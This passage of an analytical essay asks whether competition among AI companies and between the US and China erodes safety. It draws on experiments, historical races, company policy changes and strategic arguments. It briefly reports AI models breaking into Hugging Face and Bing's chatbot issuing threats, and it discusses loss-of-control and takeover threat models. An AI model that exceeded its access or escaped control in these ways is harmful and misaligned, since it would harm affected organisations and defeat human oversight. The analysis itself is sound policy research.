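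People also varied more in how they played than most of the models did. A clustering program sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven recurring patterns and left about an eighth of the records unsorted. People produced all eleven patterns, but most of the models kept to a few. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time, and every record of Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe. Pham and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify who had produced each record. It correctly identified Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 97% of the time but people only 33% of the time, because people's play overlapped with that of several models.

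It is unsurprising that people were more varied, because the human records come from 340 different people, while each model's 60 records are more like one person playing 60 times. The result still matters for anyone who wants to use language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers, because a simulated race could turn out safe or reckless depending on which model is used.

The instructions also affected how often the model took risks. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place. When the prompt gave its company's executive a strong appetite for risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

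It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new position after a round only 22% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models they compared, which may well do better. Five of those seven were small, cheap versions rather than their developers' best models.

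### Small stakes and private danger

How people behave in a game with a £2 prize is weak evidence of how a chief executive would treat a risk of human extinction. People may take more risk when they can lose only a small sum, but a player also has much less to gain than a company that expects to dominate an industry. Larger stakes could therefore either increase or reduce risk-taking.

A setback in the game also affects only the player who chose Unsafe. A player who always chooses Safe may lose the race but can never suffer a setback, whatever the rival does. In Tan's model, being cautious does not give this protection, so people might race harder if the danger were shared. But they might instead take less risk, because someone happy to gamble with their own £2 might hesitate to gamble with other people's lives. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would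 directly test the effect of shared danger.

### Scientists who race to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second, so careers are at stake. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on measures such as how much detail the experiment could detect and how well the proposed shape fits the data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index of quality that does not rely on anyone's opinion of the work.

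Competition was harder to measure. The archive's dates show when separate teams worked on near-identical proteins at the same time, which happened for about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories. But scientists may hurry because they fear rivals who don't exist. Hill and Stein therefore mainly used each protein's importance as a proxy for competition, since important proteins attract more competitors. They estimated importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's source organism and how many papers had already discussed it.

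Proteins near the top of this scale of importance (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Teams finished work on the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To check whether important proteins were just harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty. The quality gap shrank by only a tenth. They also made a comparison with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which set out to cover as many different proteins as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of them, so they had little reason to care about being first. These groups spent more time on important proteins, not less, and the quality of their structures still fell with importance, but much less steeply.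 Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two sets of researchers, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure down to roughly the 34th percentile.

This estimate assumes that importance is equally correlated with hidden difficulty in both groups. Hill and Stein think the estimate is probably too low, because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about priority.

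A survey experiment supported this finding. The researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, telling some at random that a rival team was probably working on it and the others that nobody was. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, while the rest said 17. The group with a likely rival also planned fewer checks, but scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, with somewhat larger drops for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed answered similarly. If the answers are honest, much of the time saved comes from working faster or attempting less, and only a little from dropping checks altogether.

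Competitors evidently hurry even when the penalty for losing is modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention.

Hill and Stein's study of protein structures is the best evidence that competition itself lowers standards, because it covers professionals doing their normal work and includes a comparison with people under less pressure. But a poor protein structure is not a safety failure, and another team can redo it. Hill and Stein found that later work eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive of protein structures opened in 1971. Humanity could not repair a permanent loss of control over AI this way.

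### Role-playing the AI race

Simulation games are closer to the subject but measure much less. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies and make decisions as AI grows more powerful. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

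The designers of the game decide how quickly AI advances, what an accident does and how much cooperation helps. These rules partly determine the outcome, so the 43 games are not 43 independent tests of the argument. The findings are patterns that facilitators noticed, and several of the people reporting them helped create the game. Players who sign up for an exercise about AI futures may arrive expecting a race, and they lose nothing if their imaginary country ends in disaster. Such games are better for discovering problems or strategies that nobody had thought of than for estimating how often real governments would choose a particular strategy.

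### Races with real casualties

By the spring of 1967, no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, and in that time the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. The new Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, had failed or developed serious faults in all three of its uncrewed tests. Soviet leaders nonetheless approved a plan for two crewed Soyuz craft to meet in orbit. The first ran into trouble soon after launch, its parachute failed on the way down, and its pilot, Vladimir Komarov, died.

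This fits the pattern Fernández Domingos and Han looked for, in which a competitor who has fallen behind gambles on catching up. There were other causes too. The programme had lost its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, the year before, and its managers felt pressure to mark political anniversaries. The Americans were also rushing, though they were not behind. Three of their astronauts had died in January 1967 when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a ground test.

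Both countries then stopped crewed flights for at least about 18 months while engineers fixed their spacecraft, and the United States still reached the Moon first. The accidents slowed the race because each side learned that its own equipment was unsafe. The danger was also limited to a few volunteers, and engineers in both programmes could learn from what went wrong. An AI disaster that killed everyone would not be limited to volunteers, and nobody would be left to learn from it.

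Boeing's 737 MAX shows the same pressure in a commercial race. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and by the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but chose to fit larger engines to the 737 because that was quicker. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. It also wanted airlines' pilots to be able to switch to the new model without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

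A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Managers appear to have underestimated the danger rather than knowingly accepted it in return for speed, as the formal models assume. They were trying to avoid, among other things, the extra reviews and training that might have exposed it. If AI companies behave the same way, a race could be dangerous even when every company believes its own system is safe.

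The Boeing case is an imperfect analogy for AI that cannot be controlled. Boeing's managers had reasons to save money besides competition, and we cannot observe what they would have done without a rival. Regulators could also ground the aircraft after the second crash, and Boeing could repair it.

### A race that paused

Rivals do sometimes hold back. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and scientists in several laboratories were eager to use the technique. Some of them feared that it could create dangerous microbes. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues, some of them leaders in the new field, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most. By all accounts scientists complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that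 were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

The pause worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, and their members knew one another. A scientist who did the experiments anyway would have had trouble publishing the results, and most scientists depended on the same public funders. Everyone also expected the pause to be short, so each laboratory gave up little by waiting.

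Competition put pressure on the rules for genetic engineering once there was money to be made. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. A Harvard team had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech built its gene from chemicals, so it faced much lighter restrictions, and it won the race in 1978.

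Frontier AI companies have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did, and they can do much of their work without publishing it. The pause also bound only scientists who worked openly. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme during the same decade. That programme went on to use the new genetic techniques.

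## Have AI companies weakened safety because of their rivals?

AI companies have several times released models with less testing or documentation than they had led people to expect. Critics usually blame rivalry. In some cases insiders named the rival at the time. In others the link is a guess, since a company may also hurry to please investors or because its staff think the model is safe.

### Hurried launches, 2023 to 2025

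A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft launched one in its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in Google's advertisement. Bing's chatbot produced threats and declarations of love, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

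Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was open about racing Google, saying he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In April 2023 the New York Times reported that another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, had told colleagues it would be a fatal error to worry about "things that can be fixed later". It also reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop Bard's launch because they thought its answers were inaccurate and dangerous. Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment.

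Competition clearly affected these launches, though the chatbots were far too weak to escape anyone's control. Schillace's reasoning that problems could be fixed later was roughly right for Bing, which Microsoft did fix, but it would fail for a system that nobody could switch off.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to get ahead of Google's event. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. The evidence that OpenAI chose the date because of a rival is fairly good, but it comes mostly from anonymous sources.

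In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4, while some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. Its sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible, and the number of days is a poor measure of how much testers learn. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

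Companies also published less about their safety tests, or published the results late. A developer normally releases a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing how it tested for dangers and what it found. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, promised governments to be open about how they manage severe risks. Within about a year, each of those three released a model without a card.

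| Model | Release | Safety document | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Google called the release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None of its own | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. When a document is late, millions of people may use a model before outsiders can check the company's tests, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped them. None of the three explanations involves a rival. Competition is a plausible cause, because paperwork is the easiest thing to postpone once a company has fixed its launch date, but nobody has produced direct evidence of it.

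Anthropic made a quieter change on 14 May 2025, when it amended its safety policy so that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic said that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to the risk. The timing suggests that the company wanted to avoid missing its own standard, but it isn't evidence that pressure from rivals led to the change.

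### More money, and more frightened employees

Commercial pressure was much greater by 2026. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. To profit from that spending, a frontier company has to outpace its competitors and keep customers from moving to cheap models that anyone can download. Some of this pressure would exist without rivals, because a monopolist's investors would also expect a return.

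In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Such a reorganisation could have many causes.

The most direct accusation came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that his company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its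 best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later OpenAI disclosed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

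Employees see such models before the public does, so their fears deserve attention. Coxon also gave up his job, which makes his sincerity easier to believe than an executive's. But a general warning about a race is not evidence that a company dropped a particular precaution because of it. Curi and colleagues quote the New York legislator Alex Bores, who said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

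### Promises with an exit

Some companies' safety policies take competition with rivals into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well.

OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this exception.

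The exception makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model will already help anyone build a weapon, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusal protects few people. But a system that might escape control adds to the risk of catastrophe even if a rival's system is already dangerous. If each of two systems has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, nearly double the chance from one system alone.

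OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions, and requiring safeguards stronger than the rival's doesn't help much if the rival has almost none. The exception can't release OpenAI from its legal duties, which the company covers separately in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

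Other companies had done this before OpenAI. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in the policy's second version, of October 2024, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

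### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic had nonetheless given many people the impression that it would stop training if safety required it. The original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise not to build or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards.

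Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed that language. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

According to Williams and Freund, the new policy kept every protection Anthropic already had, but it turned a commitment to stronger future security, meant to stop even governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic previously started from strict future standards that it could lower if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

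Anthropic also dropped a threshold that it was getting close to. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach this threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

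Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will match them. These promises don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the formal models. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and its current policy adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

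Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to do so. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial ended, stronger models were available. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness, and the strictest security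 standard, defined by the research organisation RAND, was "currently not possible" for anyone to meet.

Williams and Freund also mention that the old rules gave a company a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, if crossing it would trigger a pause or a ruinously expensive safeguard.

This is the best-documented case of a company weakening a safety promise because of its rivals, since Anthropic itself gave that reason. Some of its other reasons also depend on competition. If a security standard is impossible to meet, a company could wait until it becomes possible, unless waiting means falling behind. However, Anthropic was responding to what rivals might do, and it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It also gave up a promise about the future rather than a precaution it was already taking.

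The value of that promise is debatable. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that admitting this openly is better than silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic really thinks this is a collective action problem, it should be pushing much harder for regulation.

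### When companies held back

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. In April 2026 the company gave the new model only to selected organisations, so that they could strengthen their software against attack. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. By Amodei's account, the company had trained a model of this class by February and released one to the public in June, when its safeguards were ready.

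Anthropic gave up sales and probably part of its lead by waiting four months, which is a long time in this industry. This is evidence that competition doesn't always force a company to release whatever it has.

Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back doesn't contradict the formal models, though, because Anthropic was ahead at the time. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams know each other's positions, the leading team can take more safety precautions the larger its lead is. A company that held a model back while level with its rivals, or behind them, would be a much stronger counterexample. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the anonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month by the time it reaches the most capable AI it can control, which would leave little time for another delay of this length.

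A restricted release also protects mainly against misuse by outsiders. It does little about a model that escapes control inside the company that built it, and the company can still use the model in its own research.

OpenAI has also accepted delays and extra expense for safety. Curi and colleagues report that it paused parts of its frontier development after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave the break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as reasons for stronger safeguards. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs, according to Constantin. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later with extra protections. It took these precautions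 while competing with its rivals, but only after a public failure had made the need for them hard to ignore.

At the end of November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

**Customers.** Many businesses will pay for a model that does what they ask and doesn't embarrass them. Anthropic has made safety central to its reputation and has not suffered commercially. Karpf (2026), a severe critic of the company, wrote in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the AI race and had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. But Anthropic's models are also very capable, so it is hard to know whether customers are paying for safety or capability. Customers may also mean something different by safety. Mills notes that some see downloadable models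 as the safer choice, and a bank that wants to keep its data on its own computers might well agree, regardless of how such models affect existential risk.

A company that expects to be held liable for the harm it causes has a reason to test carefully, and Mills reports that President Trump and others point to liability as a safeguard. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable. Liability is a good deterrent against ordinary harms, but it is a weak one against the worst harms because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after human extinction.

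### Can companies race to the top?

Amodei (2026) believes competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he uses "race to the top" to mean that a company can adopt a good practice, show that it works, and use market forces to make others copy it. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

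Some evidence suggests that AI companies have copied Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI published a safety framework about three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind published one after about eight months. Eleven other companies now have one, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. Some companies also built filters against biological weapons that resemble Anthropic's. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

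But governments were also pressing for frameworks, so some of the companies might have written one without Anthropic's example. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul promises followed six months later.

Companies can also copy each other's exceptions, the clauses that let them relax safety commitments because of what competitors do. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its own in February 2025, and OpenAI did so that April. The order of events doesn't prove that any company copied another, either for these clauses or for the safety frameworks themselves. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new public risk reports that came with it.

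The mechanism Amodei describes depends on self-interest, because rivals copy a safety practice to get better recruits. Evidence that Anthropic profits from its reputation for safety would therefore not refute him. Relying on self-interest also limits the mechanism, because recruits and customers can reward only the precautions they know about, and few of them can see how strictly a company controls its own use of an unreleased model.

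He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The race to the top reduces existential risk only if the improvement in rivals' precautions outweighs the time everyone loses, and nobody has measured either.

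The best evidence that Anthropic is sincere would be sacrifices that bring it no publicity, or support for rules that would hurt it more than its competitors. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But he also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

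The leak led to a public argument, in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists several, including $500 billion of computing deals and quiet changes to Anthropic's safety commitments. Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's employees would have called them proof of recklessness.

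Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos and turning away companies under Chinese control. Refusing Chinese business also fits Anthropic's view that the United States must stay ahead of China, so it is better evidence that the company will give up revenue for its beliefs than that it will slow down.

Anthropic has at least kept some of its smaller promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before its target date. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

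In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a company might build dangerous AI more safely than its competitors. He argues that anyone who acts on this belief has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make building it necessary, a duty that careful work inside the company does not fulfill by itself.

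### No company without rivals

Hill and Stein could compare scientists who raced to publish with publicly funded groups that had little reason to race. Frontier AI companies have no such comparison group, because all of them have rivals. They also all have investors, a technology that changes every few months, and staff who disagree about how dangerous it is. Without competition in 2025, OpenAI might still have shortened its tests because automated ones were cheaper, or because earlier models had caused no disaster.

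Timing helps a little in judging whether rivals caused a company to weaken safety. Competitive pressure varies from week to week, so a launch date that moves when a competitor schedules an event is better evidence than a general trend towards shorter tests. The GPT-4o case is therefore stronger evidence than the missing model cards. But moving a launch date matters only if the extra testing time would have revealed something.

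The sources are also biased. Leaks usually come from unhappy employees, since those who thought the testing was adequate have little reason to call a newspaper. Companies publish their decisions to hold back, as Amodei did with Mythos, but rarely their decisions to go ahead. Blaming competitors suits companies, and it also gives critics a simple story.

The companies have records that could settle some of these cases, including the planned and actual length of each test and what executives wrote when they chose the launch date. Outsiders have mostly seen such records through leaks.

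## Does rivalry between the United States and China add to the danger?

When critics urge American AI companies to slow down, the companies often reply that China would not. That reply assumes that China is trying to build the same kind of system and could do it soon.

### Are the two countries racing for the same thing?

American officials describe AI as a race with one winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

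American policy has been less consistent. Trump revoked his predecessor's order that made developers share safety test results with the government, as one would expect in a race. But his administration repeatedly loosened limits on selling advanced chips to China, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chip there under certain conditions. Some officials argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Still, a government set on reaching superintelligence first would probably not sell its rival the most important input for building it.

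China's published plans are mostly about using AI. In 2017 its government set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for 90% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. Neither plan makes superintelligence a goal. Chinese regulators also make companies register public chatbots and test them, mainly for forbidden political content, before release. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek says it is working towards AGI. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

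Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that claims of a race go further than this evidence supports. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of these actors work in the technology industry, which gains if politicians fear that regulation would help China, though some probably believe what they say.

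He seems to be right about China's stated goals, but a secret project, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, would not appear in published plans. But data centres are harder to hide than microbes, and so far neither country has shown the secrecy that surrounded the atomic bomb.

The difference in goals may also matter less than it seems. A government that only wants AI in every factory will still support companies that build more powerful models, and one of those companies could produce an uncontrollable AI even if no one was aiming for superintelligence. The difference does affect how much risk Chinese leaders would accept to be first.

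Talk of a race could cause one, because in a trust dilemma each side races only if it expects the other to. American speeches about winning give Chinese leaders a reason to start racing, and anything they do in response will seem to confirm the speeches.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared models on a set of benchmarks in April and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and found that two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

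Other measures suggest a smaller American lead. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which immediately entered the top tier of some public rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it was well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws. That result is uncertain too, because CAISI based Kimi's hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

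Some analysts report the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the figure at about 3% by October. These figures compare performance and can't be converted into months. A gap of a few points may represent a long delay if all good models score close to the maximum on a test.

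All these comparisons use released models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for four months, so the American lead may be several months longer if unreleased models are counted.

The estimates also measure how fast Chinese companies can follow American ones, which may differ from how fast they could advance on their own. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If American progress stopped, Chinese developers would soon have no better model to learn from and might need much longer than eight months to pull ahead.

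### The case for racing to win

People who want the United States to race often agree that superintelligence could be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the danger is a reason to stay ahead. He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance. If the Chinese government had superintelligence, dictatorship could become permanent and perhaps worldwide. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody lost control of the AI.

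A country that is ahead also has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country level with its rival has no such time, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues also suggests.

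If the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, China could continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". On this view, American restraint would only delay the dangerous technology a little, and an unaccountable government would then control it.

This is a serious argument. It assumes only that China will eventually be able to build such a system, not that China is racing today.

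But a lead of four to eight months is short, and it would help very little if researchers needed years, rather than a few more months, to learn how to control a particular system. American companies are also much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so one that stopped for six months would fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese company caught up. To use the national lead for safety, the United States would need the government to slow all its companies at once, or the companies to agree among themselves to slow down.

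Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States finish building superintelligence, and then either accepts American terms or loses a conflict whose damage Americans could bear.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the case for racing and try to show that those assumptions are reasons not to race. They suppose that superintelligence would let the state that owns it overwhelm any other, including nuclear powers, and that governments know this.

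China would then have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States could try to hide the project, but construction on that scale is hard to hide. China might also hold back because it hoped to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

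The same assumptions imply that loss of control is more likely. Since other states could keep up with gradual progress, a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. Control methods that worked before the leap might fail after it, and researchers would have hardly any time to find new ones.

Even an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because the few people who directed it would have the same advantage over their own country as over China. They could use it to stage a coup and end the democracy that the United States was racing to protect.

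Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with hypothetical payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too, so even quite unreliable inspections would give it enough confidence to do so. A smaller benefit from mutual restraint would require more trust.

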